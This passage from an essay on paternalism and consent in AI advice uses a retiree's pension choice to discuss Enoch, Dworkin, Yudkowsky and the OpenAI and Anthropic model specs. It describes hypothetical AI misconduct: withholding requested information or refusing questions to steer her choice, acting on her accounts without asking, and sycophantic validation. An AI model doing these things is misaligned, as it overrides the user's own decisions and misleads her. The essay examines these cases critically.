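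Hypothetical consent can be useful evidence even if it justifies nothing. Enoch's example is the question "What would Jesus do?", which can help a believer find the right thing to do even if Jesus's choosing it isn't what makes it right. A developer who wants a training target may need only such evidence from the idealized judge.

### Deep commitments and the last word

Enoch argues that whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent depends on why actual consent matters. He compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist who objects on religious grounds, and the other is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks that doctors may treat the anxious patient, and that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling. The patients' hypothetical answers can't explain this difference, because both would refuse if they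 were awake, and we can suppose that both would drop their objections if they were rational.

Enoch argues that the Christian Scientist's objection is deeper than the anxious patient's. He borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their own desires. The Christian Scientist wants to keep her objection and act on it because it is part of who she is, whereas the anxious patient would gladly be rid of his fear. A transfusion therefore violates something central to her life but nothing central to his.

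Enoch uses the case to separate two values that people call autonomy. The first is **nonalienation**, which people have to the extent that their own deep commitments shape their lives. The second is **sovereignty**, having the last word. He illustrates sovereignty with an example about his daughter, who worries about his health and sometimes won't pass him the salt at dinner. None of his deep commitments depends on salt, but it is his body and his dinner, so she should pass it if he insists.

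Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation, because one way to respect someone's deep commitments is to do what she would agree to under conditions that bring them out. It can't serve sovereignty, because once she has made a decision that is hers to make, what she would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant. Enoch adds that a dictatorship would remain one even if its policies matched everyone's deep commitments.

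Nonalienation limits how a developer can idealize the judge. The retiree who closes the chat at the word "annuity" because a salesman once cheated her may be like the anxious patient, if she wishes she could get over her distrust. A retiree whose religion forbids earning interest is more like the Christian Scientist. A judge without her faith might tell her to put the lump sum in bonds, but that advice would not suit her life.

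Tubert's rule lets an adviser disregard desires that rest on false beliefs. An adviser who thought the retiree's religion was false might then wrongly disregard her objection to interest. On Enoch's account, her objection deserves respect whether or not her religion is true.

Sovereignty also protects choices that go against a person's own commitments. Enoch imagines a Christian Scientist who is awake, gives in to the fear of death and asks for the transfusion. Enoch thinks doctors should give it, perhaps partly because the decision is the patient's. Suppose the retiree cares deeply about her husband's security but takes the lump sum because she can't resist buying a boat. The AI can remind her what she said about her husband, but the decision is hers if she still wants the boat.

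The problem would be more acute if the AI could act for her. With access to her accounts, it might file the annuity form because she would have agreed to it. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent it if you just took it. The retiree may feel the same way about her pension, and the AI can ask her, whereas a doctor has to guess what an unconscious patient would say.

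Sovereignty does leave room to correct slips. Someone who corrects an apparent mistake in a composer's score may be respecting her say over the music, but he can't claim to be if she insists that it isn't a mistake. Likewise, an AI may assume that a retiree who typed $3,000,000 meant $300,000, until she tells it otherwise.

### Whether an answer can be paternalistic

The retiree can reject any answer the AI gives, so it may seem that none could be paternalistic. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) defines the term as interference with a person's liberty of action solely for that person's own good. On this definition, advising her to take the annuity isn't paternalistic, because she can still take the lump sum.

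But the AI also influences what she knows when she decides. Alvin Goldman discussed this kind of control in *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991). American courts often keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors might give them too much weight. The jurors can still reach either verdict, but the court has decided what they may consider, to help them reach the right one. Goldman thought such control is sometimes justified.

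Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013) gives three conditions for epistemic paternalism: someone interferes with another person's inquiry, does not consult her, and aims to make her better informed or more accurate. Suppose the retiree asks for the best arguments on both sides, and the AI silently leaves out the calculation based on 7% a year because it misleads many people. The omission meets all three. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that such interference can be justified, partly because people are often too confident in their own reasoning to seek help with it. The experiments in which AI assistants talked people out of correct answers make this argument harder to dismiss.

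Leaving something out can't be paternalistic in itself, since a two-minute explanation leaves out nearly everything. By asking for advice, the retiree also invited the AI to select what matters. But that didn't entitle it to hide an argument she had asked to see just because it doubted she could handle it. The AI can protect her just as well by showing her the calculation and explaining that it works only if the fund never has a bad year.

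Refusing to answer can be paternalistic. Someone choosing between a lump sum and an annuity might ask an AI how much tax she would owe on the lump sum. If the AI won't tell her because it thinks she should take the annuity, it is using her ignorance to influence a decision that is hers to make.

George Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that even giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic. The persuader may distrust the other person's ability to find or weigh reasons herself, and may deprive her of the chance to try. Suppose the retiree says she wants to think about her pension over the weekend, and the AI immediately gives her six more arguments for the annuity. Even if all six are sound, she will probably spend the weekend considering them instead of coming up with her own.

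If the asker requests a recommendation with reasons, giving them doesn't show distrust. It is unclear whether an AI can distrust anyone, but its developers can, and they may design it to keep arguing because they expect users to choose badly otherwise. Whether or not anyone distrusts her, arguments beyond those she requested leave her less room to think for herself.

An AI trained to win acceptance might give the asker the same six arguments, because each is another chance to persuade her. This wouldn't be paternalism, since the training would reward her agreement rather than what is good for her, but she would be under the same pressure. Replacing the idealized judge's endorsement with the asker's acceptance therefore doesn't protect her from unwanted persuasion.

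### Consent given afterwards

People who steer someone for her own good often expect her to thank them later, a justification Gerald Dworkin considered in his 1972 article. He suggested that parents who restrict a young child are betting that the child will eventually see that the restrictions were wise. He called this future-oriented consent because it depends on what the child will come to welcome. For adults, he relied more on what rational people would agree to in advance, knowing their own weaknesses. His example was Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his later orders.

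A common objection to relying on later consent is that the intervention itself may produce that consent. If later approval were enough, successful brainwashing would be justified, and so would the AI assistant's influence on Alice. The problem arises even with ordinary parents, who have years to shape the values by which their child will judge them.

Enoch gives another reason to doubt that later approval is what matters. Suppose the Christian Scientist wakes up after the transfusion and is perfectly happy about it. Enoch thinks treating her was nonetheless more troubling than treating the anxious patient, so the difference between the two cases can't depend on how the patients feel afterwards.

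Psychiatric hospitals sometimes admit patients against their will, and studies of psychiatric patients provide some evidence about how often people later approve of such decisions. In *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, Gardner, Lidz and colleagues (1999) interviewed American patients at admission and again several weeks after they left. About half of those who had first said they didn't need to be in the hospital later said they had needed it. But patients' views about how much pressure they had faced stayed much the same, and those who had felt coerced didn't generally seem grateful. In *Patients' views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation*, Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2009) found that about 40% of patients in England thought, a year later, that their compulsory admission had been justified.

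Neither study shows how many of the admissions were right. Patients who changed their minds may have recovered enough to judge better, or they may have adopted their doctors' opinion. Patients who still objected may have been ill, or they may have been correct. Patients with the worst experiences may also have been less willing to talk to researchers.

Comparing people who received different advice would help show whether their later approval is evidence that the advice was good. Suppose an AI steers 100 retirees toward annuities, another adviser steers 100 similar retirees toward lump sums, and five years later 85 of the first group are glad. If 84 of the second group are glad too, most people have probably just come to accept what they got. If only 50 are, the approval is better evidence for annuities. It still wouldn't show that the AI was entitled to steer anyone, because someone who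 is glad of the result may also think the decision should have been hers.

### A friend's refusal and a genie's obedience

Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday dealings between people, a helpful person shouldn't act on a guess about what a friend would want unless the friend would readily agree with it. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should stop.

Yudkowsky argues from the helper's weaknesses rather than Fred's wisdom. People can't reliably predict what someone else would want on reflection, and evolution has made them too eager to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's real wishes while Fred protested. He allows exceptions, such as parents and children, but calls them dangerous.

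But Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same rule to a genie. Suppose someone gives Fred a genie that tries to explain why his wish is dangerous. Fred orders it to stop talking back, and it grants the wish, which kills him. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing Fred this way and shooting him. He concludes that "different precautions apply" to genies and humans, without saying much about why. One plausible reason is that when a friend gives way, Fred still has to carry out his plan himself, so he has time to notice that it is going wrong, whereas the genie carries it out at once.

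The AI Yudkowsky had in mind would be powerful enough to shape humanity's future, and he also worried about it controlling people. He mentioned *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from harm and distress but disregard their liberty. If people did choose to live under such an AI, he expected them to want a small set of background rules they could understand, rather than an AI that optimized every detail of their lives.

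A question-answering AI usually resembles the friend, because the asker still has to act on what it tells her. If the retiree hears the case for the annuity and rejects it, she can fill in the form for the lump sum, and the AI has no good reason to stop her. But some answers leave the asker little to do. If the retiree asks for a program that borrows against her house every night and trades with the money, she only has to run it. An AI that gives one warning and then writes the program is closer to the genie.

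Yudkowsky's reasons for restraint don't fully apply to AI. An AI has no evolved urge to run people's lives, but it learns from text written by people who have one, and its developers may profit from its influence. Future AI systems may predict people's considered wishes better than friends can. For now, surrogates and software predict patients' treatment choices correctly only about 70% of the time, which isn't accurate enough to justify overriding someone who has just said no.

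### What deference can cost the asker

Deferring to the asker can also leave her with a mistake. The man on the bridge wants to cross the river, so letting him fall in would hardly respect his decision. The retiree who takes the lump sum because she expects a 7% return every year is in a similar position, but the AI shares her language. It can explain the mistake without holding her back, so it has little excuse for not telling her.

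An AI trained only for acceptance may still not mention the risk of a bad first year. If the retiree already favors the lump sum, the answer she is most likely to accept is that she is right. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* describes how long conversations with AI can become feedback loops in which the system keeps validating a user's views and responds to her feelings with apparent empathy. The institute warns that flattery changes users as well as pleasing them. By the time someone mentions the risk, the retiree may be too sure of herself to listen.

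Flattery can therefore damage her nonalienation while leaving her sovereignty formally intact. She still makes the decision herself, but it may fail to protect her husband, whose security matters more to her than anything the lump sum could buy.

A defender of acceptance after explanation could answer that a strong rebuttal and a good exam would catch much of this, and they probably would. But the developer has to decide which facts the rebuttal should raise. The natural choice is the facts that would change the asker's mind if she knew them, and choosing those requires predicting what a better informed version of her would think.

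### The published rules for ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how they want their models to treat users. OpenAI updated its description, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The update is organized around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

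*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI rejecting two ways of deciding what a user wants. A model that aims for immediate approval fails people in situations they didn't anticipate, where they most need its abilities. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own and risks paternalism. The approval OpenAI rejects is weaker than acceptance after explanation, because the user may not have heard any reasons.

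OpenAI instead wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For example, she might regret sending an angry email, or realize that a harder choice better serves her deeper commitments. This applies a modest version of the idealized-judge standard, since the model has to predict what a better informed and more reflective user would think. But the model may use the prediction only to raise points and help her reflect. It must not treat what she might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Her actual response to those points determines what happens next, which is close to acceptance after explanation. The passage also fits Enoch's distinction, because the prediction serves her deeper commitments while she still makes the decision.

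Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's position more bluntly, saying that the AI should warn people when they are being idiots, then let them be idiots. He also complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Most people would agree that a model should warn someone that they might regret an angry email before they send it. It is harder to say how many times an AI should bring up the husband's income with a retiree who says she has made up her mind.

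In the February 2025 version of its Spec, OpenAI told the assistant not to say yes to everything like a sycophant, and allowed it to push back politely when a request went against the user's best interests. A user's best interests can differ from what she accepts, so this rule is closer to the idealized-judge standard, although the assistant applies it only by arguing.

Anthropic trains its models on *Claude's Constitution*, the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, though it acknowledges that Claude's behavior may not always live up to that vision. The January 2026 version asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. This protects the asker's autonomy, but it doesn't make her acceptance the test of a good answer.

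The same version asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It also asks Claude to avoid both sycophancy and paternalism, because Anthropic considers flattery corrosive and paternalism disrespectful. It comes closest to the idealized-judge standard on dependence, where it accepts reliance on Claude that the person would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

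The retiree might be happy to leave the break-even calculation to Claude but, on reflection, want to decide for herself how to weigh her husband's security against a bequest. Claude could try to predict which parts of the decision she would want to make herself, or it could ask her.
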